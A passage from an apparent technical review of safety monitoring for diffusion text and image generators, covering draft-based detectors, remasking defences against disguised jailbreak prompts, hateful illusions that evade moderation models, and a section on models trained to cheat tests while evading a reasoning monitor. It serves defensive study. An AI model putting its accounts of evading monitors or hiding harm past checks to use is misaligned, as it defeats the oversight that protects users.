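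D²-Monitor uses this count to choose between two probes. If there are few hesitations, it takes a majority vote of the linear probe's predictions. Otherwise, it gives a larger probe the activations from the first hesitation through the last. The larger probe is trained only on such stretches. The next table shows results for the simpler of its two versions, a two-layer network. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, in percent.

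| Model | WildGuardMix: linear probe, last step | Two-layer probe, last step | D²-Monitor | ToxicChat: linear probe, last step | Two-layer probe, last step | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 76.0 | 86.9 | 90.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 77.6 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 87.2 |

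WildGuardMix contains many disguised prompts, and ToxicChat comes from real conversations. D²-Monitor scored highest everywhere, but not all of its lead comes from hesitation. On ToxicChat, most of the gain for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 comes from replacing the linear probe with the two-layer one at the last step.

The method takes very little computation. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, the published averages imply that about a quarter of the prompts went to the larger probe. After generation had ended, checking all 1,725 test prompts took 0.56 milliseconds. The linear probe at the last step took 0.31 milliseconds, and two more complicated probes that read every step took 33 and 317 milliseconds.

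About 81% of the prompts that D²-Monitor passed on in this test were disguised, compared with 47% of the whole collection. So the extra effort goes mostly to prompts where someone may be trying to deceive the model.

But the labels describe only the prompt, and a filter that reads only the prompt did equally well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, a small language model for moderation, on the same training data. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat. When they trained both systems on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, Llama Guard scored 80.4 and the better version of D²-Monitor scored 75.3, even though D²-Monitor's thresholds were tuned on some ToxicChat data. The experiment doesn't show that the drafts contain any information about safety that the prompt lacks. D²-Monitor's advantage is that it has less than a thousandth of Llama Guard's parameters.

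D²-Monitor doesn't give early warning either, because it counts hesitations over the whole generation and produces its result only at the end. The linear probe produces a score at every step, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the early scores are.

### Remasking and the cost of waiting

Correcting a response after a warning means reopening text the model has already kept. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) combined a detector with this kind of correction. Their models wrote 128 tokens in four blocks of 32, finishing each block before starting the next.

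They first measured how closely LLaDA's activations at each token resembled a pattern typical of harmful content. The resemblance was weak at the start of the first block and grew as the block filled up. Signs of harm appeared later than refusal words did in the study by Wang and colleagues, so an overseer may notice that a refusal is missing before the harm is visible.

Harmful content also tended to stay. In responses that ended up unsafe, 80% of the tokens that looked risky when the model kept them still looked risky 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps. More steps alone don't reliably remove harmful content.

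The defence by Lee and colleagues has two parts. One is steering, which operates at every step. It computes a risk score $s_t$ from the activations and turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$g_t = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_t - \theta}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

The strength $g_t$ is 0 below the threshold $\theta$, then rises to 1 at $\theta + \delta$. The program shifts the activations at the masked positions towards those typical of a safe refusal, in proportion to $g_t$.

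The other part is remasking. After the model finishes the first block, a small classifier checks the activations of its 32 tokens. If it classifies them as unsafe, the program masks the whole block again, along with 80% of the prompt. The model then fills in the masked positions while the steering continues.

To test how much timing matters, Lee and colleagues moved the check to later points, using disguised prompts from JailbreakBench. With a check at 25% progress, 59.3% of the responses were harmful. With a check at 100%, 76% were, and most of the increase had occurred by 75% progress. The paper attributes this test to Dream in one place, but the numbers fit LLaDA better, because without any defence the same judge rated 78% of LLaDA's responses harmful and only 64% of Dream's. If the model was LLaDA, a check at the end reduced harmful responses by only about two percentage points.

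At 25% progress the model has finished only the first block, so the classifier is applied to the opening of a response rather than a rough version of the whole. A monitor could do much the same with a left-to-right model, so this result is less relevant to coarse drafts than it seems.

Late correction may also have failed because it remasked too little text. The method remasks the first block and part of the prompt. If the later checks did the same, the harmful text in the other blocks stayed in place and could influence the new first block. Even at 100% progress, an operator could still discard the entire response and start again, but this would require a second full run.

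Repeating the check after every block reduced harmful responses further, from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4% of an undefended run. Lee and colleagues consider the benefit too small to justify the added computation, though an operator worried about serious harm might disagree.

Hiding the prompt matters more than reopening the response. The next table shows LLaDA's results on the disguised JailbreakBench prompts with one part of the defence removed at a time. These figures average two judges' verdicts, so they differ from those in the timing test.

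| Defence | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| Without remasking the prompt | 82.0% |
| Without the detector | 84.0% |
| Without steering | 73.5% |
| Complete | 63.4% |

Remasking the first block and steering the new text lowered the rate of harmful responses by only a few percentage points when the prompt was left intact. The harmful request was still in the model's input, and the model mostly answered it again. In a separate test, remasking all of the prompt instead of 60% cut harmful responses from 78% to 27%.

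The complete defence worked much better against some other disguises. Against one type, it reduced LLaDA's rate of harmful responses on JailbreakBench from 32.7% to 0.7%. Dream's average rate across three types fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%.

### Comparing the signals

The signals differ in how much training they need and in what their labels describe.

| Signal | Additional training | What the labels describe | Available | Effect on harmless requests |
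|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words (Wang and colleagues) | None | Finished response | Within the first 8 steps | No test with requests that sound harmful |
| End-token probability (Jeung and colleagues) | The generator | Response, though the first-step warning depends only on the prompt | First step | 1.6% rejected |
| Hesitation (Liu and colleagues) | Two small probes | Prompt | End of generation | 6–8% wrongly flagged |
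| First-block detector (Lee and colleagues) | A small classifier | Safe or unsafe state of the generation | 25% progress | Refusals up from 11.5% to 13.8% in LLaDA |

Only the refusal words need no additional training, and they appear because developers had already trained the models to refuse. Reading the activations requires training a classifier but leaves the generator unchanged. The end-token warning requires changing the generator, which only someone with access to its weights can do.

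Labels based on the finished response depend heavily on the judge. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one automatic judge labeled 64% of Dream's undefended responses to the disguised JailbreakBench prompts as harmful, while the other labeled only 7% as harmful. The study's first-block detector distinguished harmful from harmless states with an AUROC of about 0.99. Lee and colleagues don't say whether those states came from the same prompts, so this result may partly be due to differences in the requests rather than the responses.

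### What correction costs harmless users

The error rates in the table come from different prompts, so they can't be ranked directly. If 1% of requests were harmful, D²-Monitor's 6.4% false-alarm rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct would mean that only about 12% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

Long requests are a harder test than XSTest. Jeung and colleagues took the 70 longest prompts from a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. After end-token training, the share of these prompts answered fell from 56% to 47% for LLaDA and from 14% to 13% for Dream, but rose from 46% to 54% for LLaDA-1.5. LLaDA refused six more of the 70 prompts than before.

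Lee and colleagues' defence also had mixed effects on XSTest, raising refusals from 12% to 15% in LLaDA-1.5 but lowering them from 33% to 24% in Dream. A much simpler defence, which adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests, made LLaDA refuse 85% of these prompts. On this measure, reading the generation and intervening selectively was far less disruptive than adding the same instruction every time.

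A false alarm can also make an answer worse without causing a refusal. Wang and colleagues found almost no loss on school mathematics or news classification, but such tasks give a model little reason to refuse, so the results are weak evidence about borderline requests. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, LLaDA's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.5% to 73.0%, although it barely changed on a harder mathematics test. Lee and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the detector may have wrongly flagged some of the problems, causing the program to mask most of the question, including the numbers needed to solve it.

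## Counterexamples: when the draft misleads or is missing

A coarse draft helps an overseer only if the broad structure of an output correlates with whether it is harmful. Sometimes it doesn't, because the harm lies in details added late or because the broad shapes and fine details belong to different pictures. Some generators also take so few steps that they produce hardly any drafts, and training could make drafts less informative.

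### Images with two readings

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined pairs of photographs so that viewers see one from a distance and the other close up. At each spatial frequency, the hybrid $H$ is

$$H = G_1 I_1 + (1-G_2)\, I_2$$

A hybrid image combines the broad shapes of one photograph, $I_1$, kept by the low-pass filter $G_1$, with the fine detail of another, $I_2$, kept by the factor $1-G_2$. One hybrid looks like a cheetah from across the room and a tiger at reading distance. In earlier experiments, people who saw such an image for 30 milliseconds named the coarse animal, those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the detailed one, and neither group noticed that there were two.

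If a diffusion model generated this image, the cheetah would appear first. In one of their hybrids, the coarse picture fades out at about 16 cycles per image and the detailed one begins at about 48. With the example spectrum and noise schedule from the theory section, waves of 16 cycles become visible about 40% of the way through generation, and waves of 48 cycles at about 60%. Between those points, an overseer would see the cheetah but no sign of the detailed picture.

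Generators are unlikely to produce hybrids by accident. In an ordinary photograph, the edges at one scale line up with the edges at neighbouring scales. Oliva and colleagues showed that in a hybrid, edges line up among the coarse scales and among the fine scales, but not between the two groups. A model trained on ordinary photographs learns to add details that fit the broad shapes, so hybrids are mainly a problem when someone makes them on purpose.

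### Hateful illusions

People have deliberately made double images to spread hate. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 1,860 images of harmless scenes, each meant to contain one of 62 hateful words or symbols. Three annotators found the message in 1,571 of the images (84.5%). They noticed it at once in 1,031 images, but only after blurring or shrinking the picture in the other 540. The hateful message is in the coarse structure, and the details distract from it.

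The study tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The next table shows the share of images that some of these systems flagged when the message was in plain view and when it was part of a scene.

| Model | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0% | 15% | 1% | 2% |
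| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65% | 23% | 3% | 4% |
| Q16 (open-source classifier) | 70% | 85% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 90% | 3% | 4% |

Omni and SafeSearch also missed most of the plain messages, so their low scores are little evidence about the effect of hiding a message. GPT-4o is the clearest case because it flagged every plain message but almost no hidden ones. Instructions to look for large patterns step by step didn't help much, and the best vision-language model still flagged only about 10% of the hidden messages. Even when the hidden content was a single digit, no model named it more than 10% of the time.

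After Qu and colleagues blurred the images and then evened out the contrast, the share flagged rose from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 82% for Q16. But every image in this test was hateful, so a model that flagged all blurred pictures would have scored 100%. A separate experiment measured false alarms. A classifier trained on hateful illusions and on harmless ones, which hid things like digits and chairs, reached 93% precision and 95% recall. That test included no ordinary photographs, and the classifier had probably seen the same hateful messages in training.

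Newer models have the same weakness. *SMSP* (2026) reports that six multimodal models lost over 65% of their accuracy when characters were part of an illusion, while people read them almost perfectly. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 images with such text from a working moderation system, so people already use the trick outside the laboratory. The scores below measure how closely a transcription matches the real text. A perfect match scores 100, and people scored 98.6.

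| Model | Original image | Shrunk to an eighth | Shrunk to 40×40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 28 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24 | 34 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 | 38 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after special training | 89 | 50 | 76 |

Shrinking the image helped Gemini and the Qwen models but not Claude or GPT-6 Astra. An earlier paper, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), reported much better results. It tested eleven models on 112 images with hidden words or objects. Almost all the answers were wrong at full size, but 91–100% were right when the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels across. When Peng and colleagues ran newer models on the same collection, no model without special training scored above 34 on the shrunken images. They used fixed sizes, while Li and colleagues used a range. Li and colleagues also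 seem to have followed up a failed question with a hint that contained the correct answer. It is unclear whether these differences explain such a large gap, so an operator shouldn't rely on shrinking alone.

Peng and colleagues also examined why the models fail. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, but it also gives the model fewer image tokens to process. To separate these effects, they held the number of tokens at 64 and removed more detail, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 29 to 67, so the fine detail itself interferes with reading the text. Linear probes on the model's image encoder detected whether an image contained hidden text with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but identified single characters with an AUROC of at most 0.72. A reviewing system might use such a probe to send an image to a person even when the system can't read the hidden text.

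These results suggest that a draft of a hateful illusion might reveal more than the finished image, because the message should appear before the details that distract from it. No study seems to have tested this. Whether a detector would catch the message also depends on its training. FlowGuard's small, filtered pictures resemble the blurred images that helped here, but a vision-language model labelled its training data by looking at finished images. That model would probably have labelled many hateful illusions safe, which would have trained the detector to ignore them. Only the company that runs the generator has the drafts. A social network can blur the finished image, but can't go back to an earlier stage.

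### Lettering, faces and small objects

In recent generators, an early draft can show the main layout but miss harm in fine detail. *CAST* (2026) measured how well the clean estimate matched the prompt at every step. This match score stopped rising steeply at 11% progress in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, and by then the decoded estimates showed the main composition. But a small detail, such as a threatening word on a small sign, hardly affects the score.

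A rough calculation suggests that small lettering becomes readable later in generation than large lettering. Oliva and colleagues cite a finding that noise hides letters best at about three cycles per letter, which suggests that readers rely on waves of about that width. A ten-letter word that spans the whole picture would then depend on waves of about 30 cycles per image, and the same word on a sign a fifth as wide would depend on waves of about 150. In the example from the theory section, those waves become visible at about 50% and 81% progress, respectively. *FreeText* (2026), a method for improving lettering, also treats the middle and high frequencies as carrying the shapes of letters.

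Real generators can be faster than this, because the prompt often supplies the wording. In an example from the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), many lines of text were already distinguishable at step 8 of 30, although the noise level was still 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt in that run marked where each line should end. Without those marks, several lines were still ambiguous partway through, and some letters were malformed even in the last picture. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show when a monitor could read words that weren't in the prompt.

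The wording in an image can also change after generation has begun. *TextGuider* (2025) improved lettering by steering only the first 10 of 100 steps, and steering 50 to 75 steps made the text less accurate. But *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced the wording partway through generation, and starting later produced better text with less damage to the rest of the image. Both findings would be consistent if early steps determine where the text goes and later steps determine the letters. In that case, an overseer could learn early that the image will contain a sign, but not which words will be on it.

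The evidence on faces is mixed. *UIFace* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a face generator the description of a particular person during only part of the process. When the description was present only in the early steps, the resulting faces hardly resembled each other more than random faces did. Supplying it in the later steps quickly made them look like the same person. The early steps seemed to determine features such as pose and expression. On this evidence, a draft could show a man at a lectern well before it shows which politician he is. *IdentiFace* (2026), a system for drawing crime suspects, compares identities during training only in the last fifth of the noise levels, where the clean estimate is more stable.

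Zheng (2026), in *When Few Steps Are Enough*, argues instead that identity forms early. With the FLUX generator, similarity to the intended person was 0.02 in runs of one step, 0.51 in runs of four, 0.62 in runs of eight and 0.59 in runs of 28. But each run ended in a finished image, so the eight-step score comes from completed short runs, not from 28-step runs stopped 29% of the way through. The scores show that a generator needs few steps to produce a likeness, but not when the likeness appears during a 28-step run. The *UIFace* result is more relevant to timing, although it comes from a specialised model that draws only faces.

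No study seems to have timed small objects directly. Guo and colleagues visualised internal activations and found that the layout and the outlines of large objects were stable by 20–30% progress, while fine detail was still missing. Context may matter as well as size. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) tested how late a new concept could be added to an image, and found that the cutoff came earlier for things that didn't suit the scene. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did. If this also holds for dangerous objects, a knife could appear on a kitchen counter later than a rifle could in a nursery, so an overseer would have less reason to expect the rifle to appear late.

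Waiting for such details reduces the chance of correcting them. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, had a vision-language model inspect the clean estimates of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and replaced unwanted content in the remaining steps if it found any. In their examples, bodies and birds were recognisable early, but Van Gogh's painting style only later. They measured what happened to nudity with a single check at different times:

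| Progress at the check | Images that still showed nudity |
|---|---|
| No check | 62% |
| 0% | 58% |
| 20% | 12–14% |
| 40% | 22–23% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 53–54% |

The ranges cover two versions of the correction. At 0% the model had nothing to recognise, and at 80% it recognised nearly everything but had too few steps left to change it. Meng and colleagues therefore checked at both 20% and 60%, which brought nudity down to 4%. The second check applies a stronger correction to the whole picture, and with both checks only 2% of the images kept Van Gogh's style. As in Tinaz and colleagues' style edits, a feature that forms late can still be corrected if it is spread across the image. If a face or a word becomes clear at 80%, an operator would probably have to discard the image or rewind, as *TIDIER* does.

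### Generators with one or a few steps

Developers have good reasons to distil a diffusion model, which means training a copy to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. When Zheng replaced a 28-step version of FLUX with a distilled four-step version, the time per image fell from 10.3 to 1.7 seconds and the images looked slightly more like the intended person.

A four-step generator passes through only three unfinished states, at 25%, 50% and 75% progress, and a one-step generator has none. Stopping an image after a quarter of the steps saves at most 7.7 seconds with the slower version and 1.3 seconds with the faster one, so a draft check saves much less computation on the faster version. Drafts from few-step models are also harder to correct. *InverFill* (2026), a paper on filling in missing parts of pictures, points out that these models make large jumps and that changing the state in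 between can easily cause visible flaws.

A distilled generator can still be interpreted, though. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled generator that can produce an image in a single step. They used activations from 1.5 million prompts and trained a separate autoencoder, with 5,120 features, for each of four blocks in the network. Many of the features had a recognisable meaning, and switching one on in part of the image changed that part accordingly.

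To measure these effects, they ran the generator twice from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a cute pig and one for a cute bunny. Then they repeated the bunny run, but removed some of the features found where the bunny was and added features from the pig, which produced an animal with traits of both. They did this for 296 pairs of prompts covering nine types of change. One block had the most effect on objects and details, another on colour, background and style, and a third seemed to handle composition. A slower generator divides this work partly over time, whereas here the division is visible between parts of the network.

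The features also carried over without new training to a four-step version and to the original SDXL with 20 steps. Operators might therefore be able to keep a monitor when they change the number of steps. The result also suggests that separate autoencoders for each stage, like those of Tinaz and colleagues, may not always be necessary.

Surkov and colleagues wanted to understand and edit images, and did not test whether the features can predict unsafe ones. The prompt enters the network at the blocks they studied, so a detector built on those blocks might mostly detect what is in the prompt. It would also need to improve on a simple check of the finished image, which is available a moment later. In a one-step model, internal features may be mainly useful for changing the image during the pass rather than for giving early warning.

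### Training against the monitor

A developer with a good draft detector may want to use it in training, by penalising the generator whenever the detector flags a draft. The generator can avoid the penalty by making fewer unsafe images, or by making the same images in a way the detector misses, for example by adding the unsafe detail after the check.

Research on written reasoning shows that this second outcome is a real risk. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They picked a version that often cheated by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught only 1.4% of this cheating because the reasoning no longer mentioned it.

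Training can also put indirect pressure on drafts. Rewarding a larger model for shorter reasoning made that reasoning less complete and harder to follow, although nobody was training the model to evade anything. Distilling an image generator to fewer steps has a similar side effect because it removes drafts to increase speed.

Some of the damage is reversible. Anwar and colleagues gave the cheating model further training that rewarded reasoning that made its output easier to predict. They didn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose to 37%, with false alarms at 4%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share caught to only 4%.

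Neither Anwar and colleagues nor the studies of coarse drafts in earlier sections tested whether a generator learns to keep its drafts clean in this way. Han and Lee came closest by training a policy with a safety probe, but they kept the generator itself fixed. For text diffusion, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* says the in-between states are readable partly because the model's design ties them to the embeddings of real words, and it recommends that developers repeat its tests on future models.

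A generator could probably learn to produce a clean draft and add harmful content later, because an image can still turn unsafe after an early check, as in Han and Lee's attack, and a text diffusion model can overwrite words before it finishes a canvas. But image generators have less room to hide harm than reasoning models, because the harm has to be visible in the finished picture. Penalising unsafe finished images as well as unsafe drafts would remove much of the benefit of a clean draft, except for harms that the final classifier also misses.

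An experiment could settle the question for a given generator. Researchers would train it against one draft detector, then use new prompts to measure how often the detector flags a draft and how often people judge the finished image unsafe. If the flags fell much faster than the unsafe images, the generator would have learned to evade the detector. A second draft detector, kept out of training, would show whether the warning signs had disappeared from the drafts altogether or only from the part the first detector uses.
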